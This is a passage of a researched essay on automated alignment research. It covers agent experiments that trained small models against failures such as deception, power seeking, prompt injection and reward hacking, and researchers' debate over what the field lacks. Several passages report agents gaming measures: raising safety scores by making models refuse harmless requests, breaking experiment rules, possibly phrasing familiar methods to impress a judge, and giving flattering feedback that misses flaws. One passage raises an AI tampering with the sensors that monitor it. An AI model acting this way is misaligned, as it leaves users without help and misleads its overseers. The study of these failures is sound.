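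One method also failed to help a production model. The researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with data about which chat responses are more helpful, and the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical post identifies the method as expectation-maximisation, which had scored 0.78, so the test gives little evidence about whether the 0.93 method would have worked. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production, and Anthropic also describes the tested method as the agents' most effective.

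The failure seems to have had the same cause as the one on code. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, since they only asked the model to choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first, which is plausible but untested. Either way, a method built from sound published parts can depend on a feature of the models it was developed on, and reading the original papers would not necessarily reveal this.

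### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint is that the comparison was uneven. The agents had 800 hours and unlimited scoring, while two people had a week and four existing methods. The researchers could reply that automation is meant to provide this advantage, since agent time cost about $22 an hour and they could run thousands of agents at once. They also report spending far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This is a good argument for using agents on problems like this one, but it doesn't show that the agents were better than human researchers at coming up with ideas. Testing that would require comparing them with people who were also trying to come up with new methods.

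Anthropic concedes that the problem was unusually well suited to automation and that the results don't show that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It argues that the problem was still worth choosing because, if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, people could use those methods to train agents on tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a research project. But this argument depends on the methods transferring well, and the results on code and in production show that they don't always.

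Burns and colleagues identified two important differences between using small models to supervise stronger ones and having people supervise superhuman models. First, future models will probably have a detailed understanding of how people judge things, including their mistakes, so copying a human supervisor may be easier for them than copying a small model is for today's strong models. Second, today's strong models learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas a superhuman model's best knowledge might not appear in any human text and could be harder to draw out. The second difference matters especially for the agents' methods, because the top three all rely on what the strong model already represents. They could work very well on the benchmark and much less well when people supervise superhuman models.

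*Scalable oversight at Resolution* raises the more general concern that, in automated alignment research, copies of similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different ones. The undirected agents' convergence on a few ideas is consistent with this concern. In this experiment, a low score could still rule out an idea that all nine agents liked, but fuzzy tasks have no such check.

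As with Aletheia's proofs, finding a method's parts in published work does not show that the agent needed to read them. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents needed the literature more directly in their later study of ten alignment failures, by changing what the agents could read.

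## An experiment on ten alignment failures: what reading the literature added

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which teams of AARs trained small open models to behave better. Before each run, other agents searched the literature and wrote the AARs a survey of known methods. For one of the failures, Chen and colleagues also ran the AARs without the survey. This comparison is the most direct measurement so far of what published work adds to automated alignment research.

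Each run tackled one of ten failures: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, social bias, hallucination, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the model's goal). The models being trained had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers picked ones with plenty of room to improve.

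### How the agents worked

1. Four librarian agents search the web and read papers. One covers general methods of safety training, one covers methods for the particular failure, one covers its causes and measurement, and one covers recent work nearby.
2. For each method they find, the librarians add an entry to a shared survey. An entry explains the idea, says when it would help, and gives a recipe with settings that another agent could follow.
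3. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey and all the results so far, search the web again and rank a few candidate methods. Each AAR writes up its top choice as a short paper that cites at least five earlier works.
4. A monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that trains the model on text written by the AAR or by a larger model.
5. The AAR trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the result and posts it, with the code, to a forum that all five AARs can read.
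6. The AAR starts again with its notes, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

The ban in step 4 matters because the easiest way to fix a small model is to have it imitate a better-behaved one. If the researchers had allowed that, a high score might only have reflected Claude's good behavior.

The AARs also kept reading during a run. One working on sycophancy added a survey entry on two recent papers about stopping a model from forgetting its general abilities during training, with advice on applying them to sycophancy.

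### How the score works

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the AARs try to improve. For each one, the score is the share of the safety headroom that a method closes:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

This works like the PGR in the weak-to-strong experiment, except that the ceiling is a perfect score.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. This invented example shows why a method can't do well by neglecting one benchmark:

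| Share closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies it closed about 8% on the third.

The researchers also held out a benchmark that tests the same failure on different material. For prompt injection, for example, the held-out benchmark has the model use tools, which the other benchmarks do not. A capability check covers general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualifies any method that clearly makes the model worse at one of them.

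"Clearly" is a loose standard here, because with 200 or 300 questions per test, the check usually misses a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse under the best method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but ten out of ten would be an unlikely coincidence, so some of the safety gains probably came with a real loss of usefulness.

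### Results on the ten failures

The best method for each failure closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the headroom. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found rule-breaking in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts became a reported method.

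The strongest test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used Petri to choose the methods in this part of the experiment, and the trained models did better on it for almost every failure.

Most of that improvement may not have required the best methods, though. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the winner lowered it only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the pattern as an open question. If it holds more widely, an ordinary version of a known approach provides most of the real benefit, and searching for the best version adds little.

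A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a more cautious title that omits the word "Reliably". It says that the methods "largely" preserve capability and describes the human researchers' proposals as "one-shot". The main results, including all the figures on reading, convergence and novelty below, are the same in both versions.

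### Runs without the survey, the forum or the internet

To find out which parts of the setup mattered, the researchers repeated the sycophancy run with some of them missing. They compared the best score after 150 methods:

| What the AARs had | Best score |
|---|---:|
| Survey, internet and forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, but no forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and forum, but no internet | 29.4% |
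| Forum only | 20.7% |

Chen and colleagues report that removing the literature review lowered performance from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. The starting points differ because the forum test started from the full setup, while the review test excluded the internet from both runs. With web access, an agent could have looked up the papers the review covered.

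These differences are weak evidence, because each row is a single run. When the researchers repeated a run under the same conditions, the scores varied by more than the gaps in the table. The AARs also scored six points higher without the internet, and web access is unlikely to have done that much harm. If chance can produce a gap that large, it could account for the whole effect of the forum and much of the effect of the survey. The AARs with nothing to read scored within three points of those with everything.

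Even a precise version of this test would measure only what the agents gain by looking things up, since Claude Opus 4.8 had presumably learned about the main sycophancy papers in training. The similar test in mathematics, which found no benefit from a collection of papers, had the same limitation. A better test would use a failure whose best remedies were first published after the agents' training data ends, so that agents without a survey would have to invent the remedies or do without them.

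The survey could still be useful because its entries contain exact settings and warnings about when a method fails, which a model may remember badly. That would be consistent with the nine-point gap, if the gap is real.

The forum is also a kind of literature, though only a few hours old. Its advantages over published papers are that its results come from the exact model in question and that it includes failed attempts. Any benefit from the forum would therefore also be a benefit from reading, but the AARs would be reading about new experiments rather than old ideas.

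### One dominant method for each failure

The AARs' choice of methods is better evidence of how much they relied on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper about synthetic training data. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. On jailbreaks, the AARs combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 technique that edits the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests.

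Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, however, the AARs began with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better. Both methods are standard, so the AARs were still choosing between published options.

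On average, the best score in a run reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter, while the AARs were still trying several families of methods. In most runs, the AARs then settled on one family and refined it. The methods became more complicated over time, but the more complicated ones did not score noticeably better than simpler ones from the same stage of a run.

The 98% figure could give the impression that the AARs just looked up the answer to sycophancy and applied it. Another set of runs suggests otherwise. The researchers restricted what kinds of training the AARs could use on sycophancy, and recorded the best score in each full run:

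| Training the AARs could use | Best score |
|---|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For instance, the copy might see the question without the user's opinion, so that the model learns to answer as if it hadn't seen the opinion. The winning method in the unrestricted run added activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. The AAR used steering to push the frozen copy away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match that copy.

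Supervised fine-tuning on data the AARs made themselves is the closest of these to using the 2023 recipe unchanged, and it achieved very little. Most of the gain came from combining it with other known techniques. On the scale used here, that is adaptation or recombination, depending on whether someone had already combined steering and self-distillation in this way. Each row is again a single run, but the rise from 4.5% to 26.4% is much larger than any difference in the reading test.

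### How new the methods were

For the two novelty scores, difference and surprise, Chen and colleagues had three Claude models with web search rate each method from 1 to 100. The models also rated 30 ideas from human researchers on the same failures:

| | Difference | Surprise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human ideas (30) | 45 | 42 |
| Typical AAR methods (30) | 37 | 33 |
| Winning AAR methods (7) | 42 | 36 |

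On the surprise scale, a score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a sensible but less obvious adaptation built from known parts. Only a score above 80 means a new mechanism, which the judges were told is rare. The typical AAR method was an obvious combination, and the average human idea only just reached the next band. By this measure, nearly all the AARs and humans were doing literature synthesis, and the humans were slightly better at the less obvious kind.

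The best ideas for deception are a good example. A small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then agree that it is Sydney when a user offers a tip or puts the mistake into the question. The best human idea and the best AAR method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Published work had already used this approach, called consistency training, to reduce sycophancy in the same model used in the experiment.

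Both are clever refinements of a known method, but they differ in the details. The human researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model gives in. The AAR paired examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to check the statement instead of contradicting everything.

Claude models judged methods by another Claude model, and Bao and colleagues found that AI judges of novelty were unreliable and sometimes biased towards AI hypotheses. Such a bias would make the human lead look smaller than it is, so it could not explain why the human ideas came out ahead.

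In two new runs, the researchers forced the AARs to be more original by having an AI judge reject every proposal that scored 60 or less for surprise. The AARs could resubmit as often as they liked. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. So the AARs could produce less obvious methods but didn't by default.

The experiment doesn't show whether the new methods were better, because there was only one run of each kind and the results conflicted. On sycophancy, the benchmark score rose from 23% to 34%, the highest in any sycophancy run, but under Petri the new method did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41%, but the new method was far safer under Petri.

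It also doesn't show that the AARs had new insights. The 61 to 80 band includes combinations of known parts that most researchers would not think to try. An agent that can resubmit without limit may also learn to describe a familiar method in a way that impresses the judge, as the disguised copies in Gupta and Pruthi's study did.

### Thirty ideas from human researchers

The 30 human ideas came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the AARs. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures:

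| Failure | Human ideas | Highest human score | Best AAR score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

The comparison favors the humans, because the human column includes ideas that failed the capability check, such as the one on power seeking. The AARs took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

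This comparison is very uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. Each person submitted a written proposal and never saw how it performed. The AARs made about 150 attempts per failure, saw the score after each one, and could copy each other's code. The best of 150 noisy scores is probably also partly luck. Anthropic's summary of the deception results compares the AARs' best methods, which averaged 85% over several runs, with the average of the human proposals, which was 20%.

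The scoring especially disadvantages people who get only one try. A proposal that improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third gets zero, and its author has no chance to fix it. On social bias, where all four human ideas scored zero, even the AARs needed 6.7 hours to find their first method that passed the capability check and scored above zero. A fairer test of ideas would compare the human proposals with the AARs' first proposals, or let the researchers run experiments for a few days.

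The comparison is more informative about cost. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, so running five for 6.4 hours cost about $130. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost the project $1,200. For problems with a quick and reliable score, many cheap attempts at obvious combinations appear to work better than one careful attempt at a less obvious combination.

Human ideas did not help as starting points either. The researchers ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave each of a team's five AARs a different human idea. These teams' early methods were more varied, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams scored no higher than those with no human ideas.

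In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, vague starting directions helped by keeping the agents exploring different ideas. The ideas here were complete proposals, and the AARs could abandon them after a fair try. All the teams also had the same kind of literature survey, and many of the human ideas drew on similar papers. An agent given a human proposal built mainly from published methods may not learn much that it couldn't have found in the survey.

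### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The researchers also tried a much larger target, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The AAR was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model. Companies would eventually want existing models to align their stronger successors, and this setup is close to that.

In about 60 hours, the AAR tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8 after full training. It used only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. The AAR could change only the data, not the training method, so it achieved this result without any new technique.

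That is an impressive result for synthesis, but the two models were not really trained for the same task. The AAR worked directly on the Petri score that the researchers then used to compare the models, and that score covered only ten failures. Anthropic's own training has to produce good behaviour in many other situations. Anthropic calls the AAR's solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure, but that figure compares the examples needed for ten measured behaviours with the data for a much broader job. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment already, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

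The result also complicates the finding that data alone achieves little, which came from a 2-billion-parameter model and different tests. A much more capable model may need only a few good examples to produce behaviour it has already learned.

### What people supplied

People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the checks before the AARs started. This took research judgement, and much depended on it. When the researchers gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve, its best method closed 71% of the headroom. The method did almost as well on the held-out benchmark, but it closed only 2% on another and made the model worse on a third. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams worked on one benchmark each, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on tests they hadn't worked on.

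The checks also mattered, because in week-long runs on two larger models, the AARs could get much higher safety scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one of these models, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, while the best that passed all the checks got 22. The researchers had expected this and added a check for needless refusals in advance. Without it, the AARs would have made the model less useful while getting excellent scores.

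### Problems the experiment could not test

For failures with good benchmarks, this is fairly strong evidence that AARs can make substantial progress by adapting and combining published methods. But the researchers picked failures that had already been widely studied, so the AARs always had good material to work with. If new insight is needed mainly where there is little to read, we would probably not have seen that need in this experiment.

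If any failure in the experiment needed a new idea, it was most likely one with a low score. After 221 methods, three quarters of the headroom on sycophancy remained. The obstacle might be a missing idea, the size of the model, or the 30-minute limit on training. Running the same search on a larger model with more training time would help separate these explanations, because neither change would supply a missing idea.

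Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so an AAR has no score to improve. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues point out that an AAR could not try hundreds of ideas if each one took that long to test. It would have to judge in advance which few were worth testing, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at this kind of decision. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which ideas will work, so that the long tests go to the most promising ones.

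The experiment also leaves out fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. More benchmarks would give the AARs more scores to raise, but somebody would still have to decide whether those scores measured the right things.

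## What researchers say alignment lacks

For alignment problems without a score, the evidence about what the field lacks comes mainly from the people who work on them. They disagree about whether that is labour, ideas, judgement or the right institutions.

### Too few researchers

Wen and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." Handing well-specified problems to agents would free researchers for vaguer, riskier projects that need human judgement more. This is a strong argument because it doesn't require the agents to be original. Even if they only synthesize literature, the researchers they free might have the new ideas.

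In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike also argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. It would work at a human level in the researchers' own field, so Leike expects them to be able to follow what it does. Leike would make up for agents' weak research taste by having them try many ideas, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones.

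Leike also mentions an informal poll from late 2025, in which alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the tools were making each person at least 11% to 33% more productive. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the gain is probably much larger now.

One reader of Leike's essay objected that judgement is not a separate stage of research, because an agent writing the code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention. If this is right, Leike's small estimate of the time spent on taste is too low, and some of the "labour" that agents take over is also judgement.

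If the labour account is right, progress should speed up wherever labour becomes plentiful. If agents ran far more experiments on hard fuzzy tasks for a year or two and people became no better at supervising those tasks, something other than labour was probably missing. Leike partly accepts this, admitting in the essay that taste could become the bottleneck. But Leike also thinks that automating the engineering alone would help enormously, and such a result would not refute this weaker claim.

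### Missing ideas

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field mostly works on the wrong problems. His 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth explains this with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something but very hard to measure whether his work matters for human survival, and over time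 the field fills with researchers like him.

A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would hide the failure and spoil the training signal. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, can't see how to start, and goes back to something easier. She could excuse this by arguing that easier work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard part, and that argument is close to the plan for automating alignment research.

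If Wentworth is right, the published work consists mostly of results on easier problems, and an agent that recombined those results would keep working on the same problems, however well it read. The AARs' tendency to settle on the dominant published approach is consistent with this, although they were also trying to raise a score.

However, Wentworth doesn't try to prove in the postmortem that the field is looking in the wrong place. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages, and directs critics to other posts. He also concedes that people would drift towards easy problems even if those were the right ones. The story about Carol is especially hard to test, because any reason she gives for her choice can count as a rationalisation.

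Wentworth's remedy is easier to test. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see ways into the hard problems immediately, and let them form a mostly separate community. His case would be weaker if a well-funded group of this kind made no progress in several years, or if ordinary incremental work solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He doesn't propose either test in the postmortem.

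### Researchers who don't add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, has a different reason to doubt that adding researchers helps. He says that strong alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. Each follows a personal intuition about where the solution lies, and there are so many possible approaches that a talented newcomer almost always starts a new direction. In his view, assistants and like-minded colleagues might double the pace of a researcher leading one direction, but people leading other directions add very little.

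In Soares's deliberately crude model, every research direction would succeed after 30 years of study. If assistants double the pace, the first solution arrives after 15 years, whether there are five leaders or fifty. Real directions take different amounts of time, so extra leaders help a little by making it more likely that someone is pursuing a short one.

Agents could change this calculation without original ideas. If they sped up one leader twentyfold, the 30 years would shrink to 18 months. Copies of one model might also work in the same direction more easily than human leaders. But the AARs without assigned directions converged too readily, which is a disadvantage when nobody knows which direction is right.

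A clear counterexample would be several research leaders who worked together on one approach and finished much sooner than any of them would have alone. Soares seems to accept this test, since he has tried several ways of getting researchers to stack. His attempts all failed, but he says other people might succeed.

### Turning worries into precise questions

David Africa, who graded one of the shadow projects, puts the main shortage somewhere between ideas and judgement. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the hard part is turning a vague concern into an answerable question. For example, researchers have to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. They also have to decide whether a model's persona is a cluster in its internal activity, a hidden factor behind its behaviour, or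 a stable state it returns to. Three of the five research agendas that Africa considers had not found the right precise questions.

An agent can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to recognise which one captures the concern. Africa expects this kind of help to roughly double the pace of such work, and doesn't expect a larger change before about September 2027. By contrast, Africa expected agents to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months of March 2026.

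The interviews with AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) give this some support. Many participants thought AI systems lacked creativity. Two thought that generating ideas was fairly easy and that telling good ideas from bad ones was harder. Two people are very little evidence, but Kanke's models had the same difficulty when they ranked their own experiments.

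Africa says the forecast would change if a tool could quickly derive testable predictions from a proposed definition. The forecast would also change if taste turned out to be a kind of search, so that a machine could try many options to find the leaps people make by intuition. Africa notes that there is hardly any quantitative evidence about how well AI systems formalise problems.

The benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) measures a narrower skill, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. It defines taste as a multiplier on computing time, so a researcher with twice the taste of the expert baseline reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware. This could show whether agents are catching up with experts at choosing experiments, but not whether they can decide what to score, which is Africa's main concern.

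### Institutions that can't keep up

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that progress in alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold the work back more than a lack of intelligence does. Many plans for automation instead assume that the research is limited by what AI systems can do, so it will speed up as the systems become more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters therefore expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

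Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a safety test a week before a company plans to release a model. Somebody needs the authority to delay the release, a budget to repeat the test, and enough access to the model to confirm the flaw. A smarter agent would not supply any of these. If each outside audit takes the company three months to arrange, it can arrange only two in sequence during a critical period of six months.

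Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation but takes this danger seriously. People might build good automated researchers and still fail by not giving them enough time, computing power or staff. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. This is one person's estimate, but it implies that the risk depends heavily on what institutions do.

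The institutional account would be much less plausible if each new model led to a large increase in useful alignment research while staffing, access and decision-making stayed the same. The position paper seems committed to this test because it denies that productivity will grow automatically with capability. Nobody could run the test without an agreed measure of useful alignment research.

These accounts are compatible, and Greenblatt supports three of them. Africa's notes cite him once for the view that a key shortage is of skilled people to carry out research, and again for the view that the main bottleneck is a lack of taste about what to pursue. His remark about effort supports a third account.

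### What people are able to check

Carlsmith asks how people could tell whether an AI system's research was any good. Work that raises a score is the easiest to check, experimental research, which he calls "normal science", is harder, and conceptual research, which people can only think and argue about, is the hardest. His conceptual category includes overall safety strategies and early proposals for debate, which nobody could test at the time.

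Carlsmith attributes people's good record of evaluating normal science to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Evaluation is harder in fields with less access to these, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. Experimental alignment research is well placed by this standard because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

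The record on conceptual questions is much weaker. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, who complains that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or the more optimistic researcher Paul Christiano. People still "can't figure out who's right," even though both were honest humans. Choosing between two AI systems would presumably be no easier.

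Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach them.

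Carlsmith accepts that these experiments could count against his plan by showing that even the best ways of using AI to help people check research are of limited use. People would then have to rely more on evidence about the system that did the research, such as how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't.

Formal methods don't remove the difficulty either, because a proof checker can't confirm that a definition of agency captures what people were worried about. Carlsmith counts that question as conceptual, and Africa thinks questions of this kind are delaying most of the agendas.

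### Whether checking an idea is easier than having it

Wentworth replied to Carlsmith that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. He gave the example of trying to find out how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both measurements, so someone had to think of an explanation before anyone could test it. Wentworth thinks the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that people mistook this drift for reabsorption.

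Carlsmith agreed but replied that his categories concern only how people check an idea. If an AI system suggested Wentworth's explanation, biologists could probably design an experiment to test it.

Wentworth argues that people can check the ideas a system offers but not the ones it leaves out. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a paper is missing an important concept. If the model names one, the researcher can usually judge whether the suggestion is right. If it names none, the researcher has nothing to check and can't tell whether the paper is sound or the model missed the problem. Wentworth says he already gets positive feedback from models that fails to mention a basic confusion in his work. Rewarding a model for good, checkable ideas might solve the problem of omissions if the model were capable enough to find all of them, but he doubts it would work for a system of roughly human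 ability with a realistic amount of training.

Another participant suggested a lower standard, that the system should miss no more than human researchers do. Carlsmith added that the problem isn't unique to alignment. A company that asks a model for a more efficient network design can't verify that it has received the best one, and it has strong commercial reasons to improve the suggestions. Wentworth roughly accepted this comparison, as long as the system isn't deliberately hiding ideas. But he thought the methods that eventually make AI good at conceptual work might be very different from today's, which would overturn other expectations too.

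Wentworth seems right that omissions are harder to check than proposals, and Carlsmith seems right that every science has this problem. But omissions can do more harm in alignment. A company that misses a better network design wastes some computing power, while one that misses a flaw in a safety assessment might release a dangerous model.

Researchers could measure part of the problem by collecting papers whose central flaw was discovered only after a model's training cutoff, then asking the model what is wrong with them. A high success rate would weaken Wentworth's objection, at least for the kinds of flaw that people eventually find. Noticing a flaw still wouldn't be enough, since the agents in the shadow evaluations responded to sound criticisms by adding caveats.

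### Surveys of alignment researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Asked on a five-point agreement scale whether current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives, respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree". They also generally didn't think that current research covers the plausible approaches well.

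The same people were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which makes it harder to read their answers as support for the missing-ideas account. They preferred evaluations and interpretability, and rated plans to "make the AI solve it" somewhere in between. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour work in which they can make tangible, measurable progress soon, which is the streetlight effect Wentworth describes. They disclose that their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so it benefits from the conclusion that the field is too narrow. The answers date from early 2024, when AI agents could do much less research, so the rating for automated alignment may well have changed.

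Respondents to a later survey seem more optimistic. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded. Each rated some of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The second was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. All but one respondent rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements.

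The way the survey chose its respondents made this result likely, which weakens it as evidence that money and labour would bring progress. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in the listed areas, then encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. Most researchers probably think their own subject is important and could make good use of $10 million. Each area also received very few ratings, with the top-ranked one getting three for importance and four for tractability.

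The exceptions were eight areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were security engineering, and the others involved a deep understanding of models. One of these was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice abandons. O'Brien and colleagues think the eight areas probably need larger programmes that last for years. Wentworth would say that eliciting latent knowledge needs a better idea. The ratings fit both explanations, because the survey didn't ask whether more money or time would help.

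The two surveys are compatible, since a field can have plenty of useful projects and still be unlikely to finish in time. Neither had respondents choose the main constraint from among labour, ideas, judgement and institutions.

### Who benefits from each account

People tend to describe the bottleneck in ways that favour their own kind of work. Anthropic sells the models that would relieve a shortage of labour, and it supported the experiments that Wen and colleagues cite as evidence that automation is practical. Wentworth wants more people with the kind of broad technical education he gave himself. Africa describes strategic judgement as the core function of Africa's own team and suspects it will be automated last. They could all still be right, since people also choose their work according to what they think the field needs.

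If Wentworth is right that people who attempt the hardest problems tend to give up and leave, surveys of current researchers will miss many of those who found the problems intractable. Recruiting through a forum concerned with AI risk could instead bias the results towards pessimism, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Statements against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though the company he works for would benefit if alignment looked nearly solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but says the larger problem is unsolved. Leike and Wentworth disagree about what to do next, but they agree that work so far has not solved the problems that are hardest to check.

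## What the share of synthesis implies for plans to automate safety work

How much agents could speed up alignment research depends on which parts they can do faster and how much of the time those parts take. Let s be the share of working time that goes to literature synthesis. Suppose agents do this part k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

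Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. For simplicity, synthesis here includes the routine coding and experiments that go with it, and all other research work counts as new insight and research judgement.

Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, eight of them spent on synthesis. If agents did the synthesis ten times as fast, those eight years would shrink to 0.8. The other two years would remain, so the whole programme would take 2.8 years, a speedup of about 3.6 times.

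| Share of synthesis (s) | Total speed-up, k = 10 | Total speed-up, k unlimited |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |

If half the work is synthesis, agents that do it infinitely fast would only double the pace of research, and agents that do it ten times as fast would already get most of that gain. The remaining work also takes up a larger share of the time. In the ten-year example, insight and judgement grow from 20% of the time to 71%. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and limiting further progress.

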